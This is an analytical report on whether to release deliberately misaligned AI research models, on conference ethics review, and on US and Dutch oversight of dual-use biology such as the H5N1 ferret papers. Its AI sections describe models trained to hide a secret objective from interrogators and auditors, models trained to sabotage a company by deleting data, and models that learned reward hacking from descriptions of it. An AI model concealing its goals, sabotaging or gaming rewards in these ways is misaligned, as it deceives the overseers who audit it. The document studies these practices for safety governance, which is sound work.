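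The team kept five of the flaws out of the second stage to see whether the model would exploit them anyway. It did, which suggests it had learned to please the reward model in general and had not just memorised a list of habits. After the final stage, an AI interrogator almost never got a confession in 100 attempts per test, even when the team told it the secret. Two indirect ways of questioning that had sometimes worked on Anthropic's original model also failed. The team did find an internal signal that was active when the model exploited a flaw, but only someone with the weights could have looked for it.

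Sheshadri and colleagues "openly release" the model and its training data. Most of the model's habits are silly, but it also avoids advising people with health problems to see a doctor. Their announcement doesn't mention misuse, restrictions on access or an outside reviewer. They may have considered the risk privately and thought it too small to mention.

Other people have used the release. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up study, compares the model's internal activity when it hides its objective with its activity when it admits it.

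### Researchers who kept their models private

Other researchers who made misaligned models decided not to release them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a way to detect misalignment during training, using models fine-tuned on harmful data. Its ethics statement says that the models are for research only and "are not released to the public", and that people could misuse the findings. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also kept its fine-tuned models for evaluation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) says that any models with a high risk of misuse "have not been and will not be publicly released". It considers its datasets too narrow to pose such a risk.

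These reasons are brief, and differences in danger don't seem to explain the different decisions. The data in the monitoring study included harmful medical, financial and recreational advice, much like the data used to train the models that Turner and colleagues published. The decision seems to depend largely on who made the model.

Some researchers treat the data and the weights differently. One dataset on Hugging Face contains 24,000 examples of harmful advice about law, childcare, home repairs and driving. Its makers restrict access to it because the datasets it builds on have passwords to deter scrapers. The code that produced the dataset belongs to the developer cds-jb, who has also published a misaligned adapter, *em-bad_medical-broad*. On the model card, cds-jb describes the adapter as a research artifact and tells people not to deploy it or serve it to users.

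### Whether to publish the weights

The main defence of these releases is that the models are of little use to criminals, because they give bad advice to everyone, including people who misuse them. Someone who wants help with a crime would do better with one of the thousands of models on Hugging Face that have had their safeguards removed but still give helpful answers. Since those are already available, the emergent-misalignment models probably add almost no risk.

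Publishing harmful models helps research, though it's hard to say how much of the benefit depends on releasing the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studied three published model organisms and trained copies of them, which came out close to the originals. The originals were valuable as a standard for judging the copies. But if an outside team can make a good copy from published data, withholding only the weights does little to stop a competent misuser, and publishing them saves a competent researcher only some time and computing costs.

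Public models also help when people dispute a result. A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues argued that the original finding was weaker than it looked. By the commenter's account, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of the questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but to only 5.7% of those they had registered in advance. That was about the same as the 5.2% for a GPT-4o with its safeguards disabled. The commenter also thought it was a fairly short step from bad medical advice to bad advice in general. Turner and colleagues disagreed, and anyone can now test the open models with new questions to see who is right.

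Critics can object that other people will reuse the models without the researchers' care. FriendliAI, a commercial host, lists the adapter that cds-jb told people not to serve. Featherless, a company that runs open models for customers, lists another misaligned model in *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-es-em-bad-medical-advice-epoch-1-deberta-nli-reward* (2026). Such listings may well be automatic, and they don't show that anyone uses the models. Featherless also explains that the model it lists is a research artifact.

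A copy without that explanation would be more worrying, especially if the model hides its bad trait. A user will probably notice strange, hostile answers within a few questions. But the Llama model and those in AuditBench were trained to conceal their behaviour, so someone could rely on a mislabelled copy for a long time. Uploaders have already given generic names to the celebrity models they moved from Civitai to Hugging Face.

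The training data poses a different problem, because AI developers collect much of their text from the web and a model can pick up a behaviour from descriptions of it. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses work by Hu and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) went on to do it. Researchers could respond by sharing new threats only through private channels, but the post points out that this would shut out people outside the leading organisations.

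This argument applies much more to data than to weights, because weights are files of numbers, which are useless to a program that collects text. The invented documents about reward models are the sort of text that should be kept away from such a program. Encrypting them and publishing the password adds about a minute of work for an honest researcher, so there is little reason not to do it.

The most serious objection is that today's releases set a precedent for stronger models. Anthropic has trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, to test whether its audits would detect this. An outside team could do something similar with GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that produced working browser attacks in Anthropic's tests, and publish the resulting model out of habit. The team could no longer argue that its model is too weak to matter. Neither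 Turner and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues name a level of capability at which they would stop publishing.

Reviewing every research model by hand would be tedious. The research group FAR AI alone lists 632 models on Hugging Face, not all of them harmful. A more practical rule would be to publish freely when the base model is weak and the bad behaviour is obvious, and to ask for an outside opinion when the base model is strong or the model hides something that could hurt a user. Under that rule, the doctoral student could publish the financial chatbot with a plain warning and restrict access to the training data.

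### What conference ethics review covers

If the student submits a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, someone outside the project may ask about the release. Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), ordinary reviewers and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee them, can flag a paper for ethics review. Ethics reviewers then read it and write comments, which the authors can answer. Ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but the program chairs can reject it on ethical grounds in extreme cases. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS asked each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers and do most of the work between 6 and 20 July.

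Under its code of ethics, NeurIPS expects authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. But NeurIPS also asks authors to make weights and other materials accessible for outside scrutiny, so the student could cite the code in favour of either choice. Authors must also answer a checklist question about safeguards, which calls only for a "best faith effort". *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* answered "N/A" because its models were not being released.

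Reviewers are unlikely to examine the model itself. NeurIPS accepts up to 100 megabytes of supplementary code and data, whereas a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes at the usual precision. A small adapter would fit, but reviewers don't have to open the supplementary material.

Timing is a bigger problem because NeurIPS lets authors post a paper publicly before review, and many upload the weights at the same time. By the time an ethics reviewer recommends restricting access in July, people may have been downloading the model for months. If the authors violated the code, NeurIPS can revoke the paper's publication and inform their employers, but it has no control over files on Hugging Face.

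Other conferences have similar rules. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences on language processing, suggests gated release as one way to reduce a model's risks. Some security conferences put more of the burden on authors. According to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), they reserve the right to reject a paper if its authors give too little evidence that they dealt with ethical and legal concerns, and they have research ethics committees that examine flagged papers in depth.

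### How often ethics review changes an outcome

Ethics review rarely stops a paper. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that the authors made changes. It eventually published all eight. Review clearly affected the decision on about one submission in a thousand. It may have improved others, since ethics reviewers sometimes recommended new experiments or limits on distributing data and code.

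Chance also played a large part in which papers got an ethics review. NeurIPS sent 882 of its submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The organisers later searched for keywords to find papers that reviewers had missed.

Figures from later years are similar. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 81 flagged papers in the datasets track, 31 of which had confirmed problems. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four. NeurIPS (2023) reported 502 flagged papers the next year but gave no outcomes. At the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reviewers flagged 391 papers, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024). The ethics committee recommended rejecting four. Only one of those was then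 submitted to the conference itself, which rejected it.

None of these organisers counted how often a flag led authors to restrict access to a model or withhold it. The closest evidence comes from ICLR, another large conference, which publishes its reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 submissions. The annual number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They then traced 446 rejected or withdrawn papers that authors had resubmitted or posted elsewhere.

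In 217 of these, the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed how they discussed it. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for example by removing personal identifiers or restricting access to data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. The study can't show that a flag caused any particular change, and it doesn't include projects that authors abandoned because of a flag.

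Nishi and colleagues also conclude that authors are more willing to change what they publish than what they study. That is mildly encouraging for model organisms, because a reviewer can ask for gated access without asking anyone to redo the research, as long as the request comes before the upload. Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences require a short ethics submission early in a project, before the student has any weights to publish.

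## How life-science institutions review dangerous research before it starts

Biologists in the United States already face the kind of early review that Nishi and colleagues recommend for machine learning. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, issued its first safety guidelines for genetic engineering nearly fifty years ago, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). The government has since added rules for research that someone could misuse.

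A researcher seeking a federal grant to work with a dangerous pathogen is the first to assess the proposal. A committee at the researcher's university reviews it next, then the funding agency and, in the riskiest cases, an outside panel. These reviewers get most of their power from federal funding, so they have far less influence over work funded by other sources.

### Accidents and misuse

Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as a laboratory infection or an escape. In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed many workers to anthrax by sending another laboratory live bacteria that they thought they had killed. Biosecurity means keeping pathogens, and sensitive information about them, away from people who would steal or misuse them. A month after the anthrax mistake, government researchers found vials of viable smallpox virus in a laboratory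 cold room instead of a secure store. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes both incidents in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023).

Good biosafety doesn't guarantee biosecurity, because a team can carry out an experiment without an accident and then publish results that would help somebody make a weapon. Officials use the term "dual-use research of concern" for life-science research that is meant for good but whose results could readily be misapplied to cause serious harm. Harmful AI models raise mostly the same problem, since the main worry is what people will do with the weights once they have them.

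### From the ferret experiments to Executive Order 14292

In 2012 two teams reported altering a dangerous bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature. Critics asked why anyone had let them make it.

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research that year and gave universities their own duties in 2014. Researchers had to check whether they were using an agent on a fixed list and doing one of several listed kinds of experiment. If both were true, the university assessed the risk and wrote a plan to reduce it, which the funder had to approve. Every agent on the list was also a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin so hazardous that laboratories must register with the government and accept inspections to keep it.

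In autumn 2014 the government also paused funding for gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, if the work was expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH identified 21 affected projects. The pause ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. The department's framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent and that could probably spread widely and make many people seriously ill.

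In May 2024, a single policy combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pathogens. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave it an A minus in Zimmer and Mueller's (2024) report for The New York Times. He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Many people at universities who would have had to apply the policy found its language ambiguous.

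The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that same week President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a stricter replacement. NIH suspended funding for the affected projects in June. The administration then missed the order's deadlines for new rules, as Reason (2025) reported that September. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told the magazine there was no practical reason for the delay. The administration released the new policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July.

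### Three proposals in five years

The 2017 framework is the best test so far of whether a national panel can screen dangerous research in advance. Funding agencies within HHS had to refer any proposal that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The panel then applied eight criteria, including that the likely benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could do the work safely, and that no safer method could answer the question equally well. The agency did not have to follow the panel's recommendation.

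By September 2022 the panel had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH and all on influenza. Two were projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and they could continue after the panel's 2018 review. The panel would have accepted the third with extra safeguards, but NIH says it funded a more cautious version that replaced the enhanced pathogens with other methods.

Only three projects were reviewed, perhaps because few scientists propose such work, because they redesign it before they apply, or because agencies failed to refer proposals they should have. GAO could not rule out missed referrals, because HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, and two officials could read the same proposal differently. The 2014 pause affected 21 projects, which suggests that agencies may have missed some, but the pause used a different definition, so the difference does not show that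 18 projects escaped review.

GAO concluded that the framework did not fully meet the five standards it expects of any body that oversees rare but disastrous risks: the ability to carry out reviews, openness, expertise, independence and the power to enforce its rules. It recommended that HHS define the key phrase and tell the public more about who sat on the panel and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not acted on either recommendation, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Because HHS reports the number of higher-risk projects it supports only to other parts of the government, according to the same report, outsiders can't check whether three was the right number.

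Even an open and well-defined review would have had to weigh benefits and risks that experts disagree about. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, seven said this research had advanced scientific knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven thought the advances only incremental. Four said it had helped lead to vaccines and treatments, and the other four disagreed. One expert was convinced "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, while the others could not name any outbreak that had definitely come from it. A panel can judge whether a laboratory is competent far more reliably than it can weigh the possibility of a vaccine against the small chance of a pandemic.

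### What the 2026 policy bans

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) removes part of that judgment by refusing federal money for a whole category, "dangerous gain-of-function research". A project belongs to the category if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could also do serious damage to society, for instance to public health, farming or the economy. The outcomes are:

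1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules)
2. interfering with useful immunity to the agent, or with a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resist drugs or other useful treatments, or helping it escape detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
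5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. producing an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

The policy also creates a wider category of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after the outside panel has reviewed it. A project belongs in this category if experts would expect "a non-trivial likelihood" of one of the seven outcomes. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. A substantial risk leads to a ban, but the policy doesn't specify how large a risk must be to count as substantial. GAO had criticised the 2017 framework for a similar omission.

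The older dual-use policies started from a list of agents. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the new one starts from the potential consequences of the research. A list is easy to apply because a researcher can look up the pathogen, but it is out of date whenever a new disease appears. HHS officials hesitated to make the COVID-19 virus a select agent because that would have burdened the hospitals and laboratories that were testing and treating patients, and the law let them waive the requirements for only 60 days. In November 2021 HHS listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of the COVID-19 and original SARS viruses. A rule based on consequences covers a new virus from the first day without involving hospitals.

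The policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, so it covers ordinary bread mould. Changing the hosts that a microbe can infect is also a common step in harmless research. The outcome of a review therefore depends almost entirely on whether reviewers predict that a project could seriously damage society.

### A proposal on drug resistance

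Suppose a virologist asks NIH to fund a study of whether a flu virus can become resistant to a new antiviral drug. Doctors would want to know this before relying on the drug, but the study might produce a resistant virus, one of the seven outcomes.

Before applying, she must state in writing whether the project meets either definition. If it might, she prepares a first analysis of its risks and benefits with her university's institutional review entity. This is a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The policy encourages universities to include local residents and members of their biosafety committee on it. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

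Under NIH's existing guidelines, the biosafety committee must separately approve the containment and safety practices before anyone at an NIH-funded institution starts work with genetically engineered material. It can hold up the virologist's experiment even if everyone else thinks the research is worthwhile.

NIH checks her statement and looks for risks that she and the university missed. If NIH wants to fund the project, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk, and sends both to the panel. The plan has to change the experiment so that it will not become dangerous gain-of-function research, perhaps by using a weakened strain. A more secure laboratory is not enough. The 2017 panel could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if the benefits were great enough, whereas the new panel's main task is to confirm that a project stays outside the banned category.

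The policy is not entirely consistent about whether a large benefit can justify a dangerous project. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm, which suggests that it can. The definition of a risk plan suggests the opposite. It even rules out using such a plan to allow "potential" dangerous research, which the policy elsewhere permits after review.

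| Reviewer | What they can refuse | What backs the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | To propose the work, or to continue it | Loss of grants for a false statement or a missed danger |
| University | To certify the application or approve the containment | Loss of the university's own federal funding |
| Funding agency | To pay | Control of the grant, which it can suspend or end |
| Outside panel | To recommend the project | Nothing of its own, since the agency decides |

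If NIH funds the virologist, the university's review entity checks at least once a year that she is following the plan. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, she must stop immediately and tell the university and NIH within 24 hours.

The review entity writes the full assessment together with the investigator, and the panel then relies on that document. This weakens the review, because the people who should be checking the investigator's claims have helped to write them and usually work for a university that wants the grant.

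### Who runs the outside panel

The policy requires the federal funding agencies to set up a single panel for the whole government, called the independent third-party review body. Its members will be officials and outside specialists in fields from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The policy doesn't say who appoints them. Secondary accounts disagree about the panel. University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* refers to "a sponsor's own" body, which suggests that NIH and the Department of Defense would each have one.

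The panel is not fully independent, because the agencies whose projects it reviews also create it. It can only make recommendations, normally within 90 days, or within 30 if an agency requests a faster review because of a declared emergency or national security. A negative recommendation should still be difficult to ignore. Agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, so an agency that overruled the panel would have to argue that the panel had misclassified the project. Bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have created an independent board with the power to approve funding as well as review it.

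In other respects the panel addresses GAO's complaints about its predecessor. It has to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. It also receives researchers' statements that their projects are not dangerous, and may randomly audit up to a quarter of them each year. Under the 2017 framework, its predecessor saw only what agencies chose to send. The audits could show how often researchers and universities miss a danger, if the panel has enough staff to do them.

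### Penalties and dates

A researcher or university that breaks the rules can immediately lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. Grant agreements will also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for several times the money it lost, so a university that knowingly certifies a false statement could owe far more than the grant.

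The penalties also cover failing to "recognize and report" research that unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous. This gives researchers a strong reason to watch their results carefully, but the policy doesn't explain how agencies should treat a scientist who honestly fails to recognise a danger.

The deadlines run from 20 July 2026. The agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the panel and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities. Universities have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to form their review entities and appoint the certifying official. The mid-November start date given in some news reports is only the deadline for the guidance.

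Meanwhile, the work that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remains paused, as the agency confirmed in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, whose latest entries date from mid-November, still advised researchers to watch for agency guidance. Some projects have now waited almost a year and a half for a review procedure.

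### What outsiders know about university committees

The system relies on university committees because no national panel could read every proposal. There is little public evidence of how well these committees judge proposals. GAO found that HHS agencies' procedures for assessing risk generally matched the standard biosafety guidance, but that finding covers written procedures at funding agencies, not university committees' decisions.

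Outsiders have only recently been able to examine biosafety committees' decisions routinely. Since June 2025, NIH has published the membership of the committees registered with it and has expected universities to post the committees' meeting minutes. Readers can tell from the minutes whether a committee discussed a project's risks or merely approved it, but not whether another committee would have decided the same way.

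NeurIPS tested whether its own ethics reviewers agreed with each other in 2021, and its two committees mostly flagged different papers. Universities could run a similar test fairly cheaply by sending a few dozen invented proposals to several committees. The new policy makes such a test more important, because committees that once checked proposals against a list now have to decide whether a result could seriously damage society.

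In August 2026, NIH proposed a new biosafety policy that aims, among other things, to strengthen the committees' role. According to NIH's table of the changes (2026), the current guidelines apply to engineered genetic material, and the draft would also cover naturally occurring agents that cause human disease. So the current guidelines don't require a laboratory to get a committee's approval before working with an unmodified pathogen, although other rules may apply.

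The draft would also require universities to use standard templates for minutes and accident reports, which suggests that committees now record these differently. A university would need NIH to approve a written assurance of compliance every four years. Public comment closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet adopted the draft. The draft mainly covers biosafety, so it would probably do more to make committees consistent about containment than about misuse.

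### Too permissive or too restrictive

The government's main argument for the new policy is simplicity. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that coordinated the 2017 panel, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". Everyone involved in a project must confirm that it isn't in a banned category before the work or funding goes ahead. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) stresses that the government has never before explicitly prohibited such research. ASPR and Bhattacharya both expect independent review and stronger enforcement to protect the public.

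Some scientists who want tighter control doubt that the standard is clear. Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the executive order in 2025, though other experts already found its wording vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. After reading the policy, he told *Science* that agencies could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was more critical in the same article, saying she thought the government intended "to put a chill on" all kinds of infectious-disease research.

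The American Society for Microbiology makes a more practical objection. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it said that the policy defines the affected categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. That would help with the government's concern about accidents, but not with its concern that someone could misuse published results.

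Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asked in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) what gap another oversight committee would fill. GAO's findings are a fairly good answer. The old panel reviewed three proposals in five years, nobody had defined which proposals it should review, and the public knew little about how it worked. But a panel with a clearer mandate and random audits could have fixed much of this without a ban.

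The government has produced a single standard, but it is wrong to call that standard clear. A plan to recreate an extinct human virus is obviously a problem. The virologist with the antiviral drug needs guidance, because the policy protects the development of essential medicines but also lists drug resistance among the dangerous outcomes. If she guesses wrong, she could lose five years of funding, and if she asks for a review, she may wait three months or more. She could reasonably choose a different subject, and no annual report would record that loss.

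Agencies could solve much of this by publishing guidance with worked examples of projects that need no review. The penalties do correct an older problem, though. A researcher who judges her own proposal has an interest in finding it harmless, and the risk of an audit gives her a reason to be honest.

### Work without federal money

The ban applies to federal funding, so it doesn't prohibit the same research done with private money. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require a new law, and has asked a working group to consider further measures. In 2016, its advisers had already recommended oversight regardless of who pays. In 2023, GAO still described HHS's oversight of privately funded research on enhanced pathogens as limited.

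How far the policy applies to a private project depends on where the work takes place. A university that receives federal life-science money has to assess all its life-science research, including work that a foundation or company pays for. Each year it must report any privately funded project that meets either definition to its main federal funder. The policy strongly encourages, but doesn't require, the university to prevent the dangerous projects. Still, few universities would want to report a dangerous project to the agency that pays for most of their other research.

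US federal agencies can't fund life-science research in countries of concern, or by institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. This ban doesn't cover purely computational research unless such an entity is involved. Before funding life-science research elsewhere abroad, agencies must judge whether local oversight is good enough.

The policy does not require a company or private laboratory without federal funding to form a committee, assess its projects or tell anyone about them. If it holds a select agent, it must still register and accept inspections, but a newly discovered or newly altered pathogen may not be on the select agent list. The policy encourages such organisations to adopt equivalent procedures. Failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future federal grants and contracts, but this matters only to those that expect to apply.

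## How journals and governments have held back finished biology papers

A finished biology paper raises almost the same problem as a trained model, because the work already exists and the remaining question is who may see it. But a journal can publish a paper's conclusions without its method, while nobody can remove the dangerous part of a model's weights as cleanly. The best-known attempt to withhold methods this way, in the papers on two bird flu experiments with ferrets, failed.

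### The request to remove the methods

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus airborne. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, though the true proportion is probably much lower because mild cases go unrecorded. The virus had not evolved to spread easily from person to person. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment and submitted his paper to *Nature*.

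NIH had funded both projects. *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, according to Enemark (2017) in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*. In 2005, this panel of outside experts had supported publishing two papers that revealed the genetic traits of the 1918 pandemic flu virus. This time it voted unanimously against publishing the full text. On 30 November it asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations, according to the editor's statement in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*.

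The board still wanted the world to know that H5N1 could evolve this ability. It recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and that the authors explain the benefits of the work and their safety measures (NIH, *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research*, 2011). HHS agreed and passed the recommendations on to the authors and editors, but described them as "non-binding".

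Fouchier and two colleagues replied that people with bad intentions didn't need the paper, because other scientists had already published methods for making similar viruses. Enemark answers that collecting scattered information and explaining it clearly takes time and skill, and that a paper saves its readers this work. Kurenkov made the same point about GPT-4chan's finished weights.

### The search for a way to share the full text

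The board's plan depended on getting the missing details to the flu researchers who needed them. In December, NIH said the government was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, thought many flu researchers had such a need. He later explained that full publication was the journal's "default position" because there was no mechanism for getting them the information.

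Since 1985, US policy had allowed scientists to publish fundamental research freely unless the government classified it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that this policy did not allow for a redacted paper unless the government invoked export controls. Classifying the work was impractical because the scientists had done it in an unclassified setting.

Foreign relations made selective sharing even harder. Developing countries supplied many of the H5N1 samples under a 2011 agreement meant to give them a share of the benefits. NIH director Francis Collins warned the board that withholding the methods might jeopardise this agreement. Somebody would also have had to decide which scientists in those countries qualified for access, and find a legal way to stop them passing the text on.

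Officials did once share the details under controlled conditions. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting of experts about the two papers, and the Dutch government licensed the disclosure of Fouchier's technology there. According to Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012), the record of a committee debate in the Dutch parliament, only nineteen named people could receive the information, they had to return any material at the end, and a Dutch official supervised. This arrangement may have been secure, but it wouldn't have helped a laboratory in Egypt that wanted to check a new virus sample against the list of mutations some months later.

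The experts at the WHO meeting recommended publishing the papers in full. Dutch ministers wanted specialists in biosecurity and weapons control to review them before publication, because the experts at the meeting had mainly considered public health.

### Why the board changed its mind

The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March. Its members read revised manuscripts, questioned Kawaoka and Fouchier, and received a classified security briefing and unpublished data on the virus in the field. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, they recommended publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had clarified some scientific points.

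NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The main one was that the mutations no longer appeared to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so Fouchier's revised paper seemed unlikely to enable misuse in the near term. Enemark notes that none of the ferrets that caught the modified virus through the air had died. The field data also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and the majority feared that American redaction would damage international cooperation.

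The six dissenters had read the same manuscript and heard the same briefings as the twelve people in the majority, but they disagreed about the facts as well as the balance of risks. They thought Fouchier's viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as the original strain, which would make the paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

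The lack of a mechanism for sharing the full text probably also influenced the vote, although the majority did not give it as a reason for publishing. In December the board could recommend redaction on the assumption that trusted researchers would receive the redacted methods, but by March redaction would have kept them from almost everyone. The whole board, including the dissenters, called the need for controlled access critical and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

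*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June 2012.

The board could not have stopped either journal. US law at the time also did not prevent scientists from publishing such work online themselves, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). NIH had some influence as the funder, because its terms required even foreign grantees to follow NIH policies and relevant US regulations, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But the US government released its first policy on dual-use research only around the time of the second vote. Only the Dutch government used a legal power over publication, under a law written mainly for goods.

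### The Dutch export licence

Under a 2009 EU regulation, exporters needed a licence to send listed "dual-use" items (those with both civilian and military uses) out of the EU. The list included H5N1 and the technology for modifying it, even in the form of documents. Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for licences, told parliament on 8 March 2012 that submitting the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, would therefore be an export. He provisionally took the same view of publication in a Dutch or other European journal, since people outside the EU would read it too, but he conceded that this was debatable. No European government had required an export licence for a scientific manuscript before.

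According to Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, the government used export law because officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available. Fouchier's laboratory already had a permit for its work with genetically modified organisms, but Bleker explained that the permit covered only the protection of people and the environment. The officials who issued it had not judged whether the research was desirable.

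Fouchier at first intended to submit the revised paper without a licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). Doing so carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. After officials held a closed meeting in The Hague with scientists and security experts, he changed his mind and applied under protest. Bleker granted the licence on 27 April.

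The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed an export licence. Its lawyer cited the regulation's exceptions for information already in the public domain and for basic scientific research. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland rejected both arguments. It found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by selecting and describing the necessary genetic changes, and it treated *Science*'s interest as a sign that the findings were new. It also held that the research was not basic, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal. In the court's view, researchers could not decide this question for themselves, because that would undermine states' duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

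Fouchier's legal arguments were hard to reconcile with his case for publication. He had told the public the findings would help scientists spot dangerous strains and test vaccines in advance, which are practical aims. If the methods were already well known, publishing them would add little risk but also less benefit. Kilcher's case for publishing GPT-4chan had the same weakness.

On 18 June 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the ruling without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. According to Kanetake in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, the court found that Fouchier, who had asked for a licence and got it, had suffered no damage, so the district court should not have heard his claim.

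The Dutch government considered its approach vindicated, according to Arms Control Law, but the annulment removed the only judgment in its favour. Van der Bruggen told the site in an interview that most people still believed the licence requirement applied. A researcher who disagreed would have to go to court before applying or after a refusal, and might have to delay a paper for years. A researcher who applies and gets permission cannot challenge the requirement.

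Export law relies on a list, as the older US dual-use policies did. The Christian Democrat MP Ormel pointed out in the 2012 debate that a newly designed virus would not be on it.

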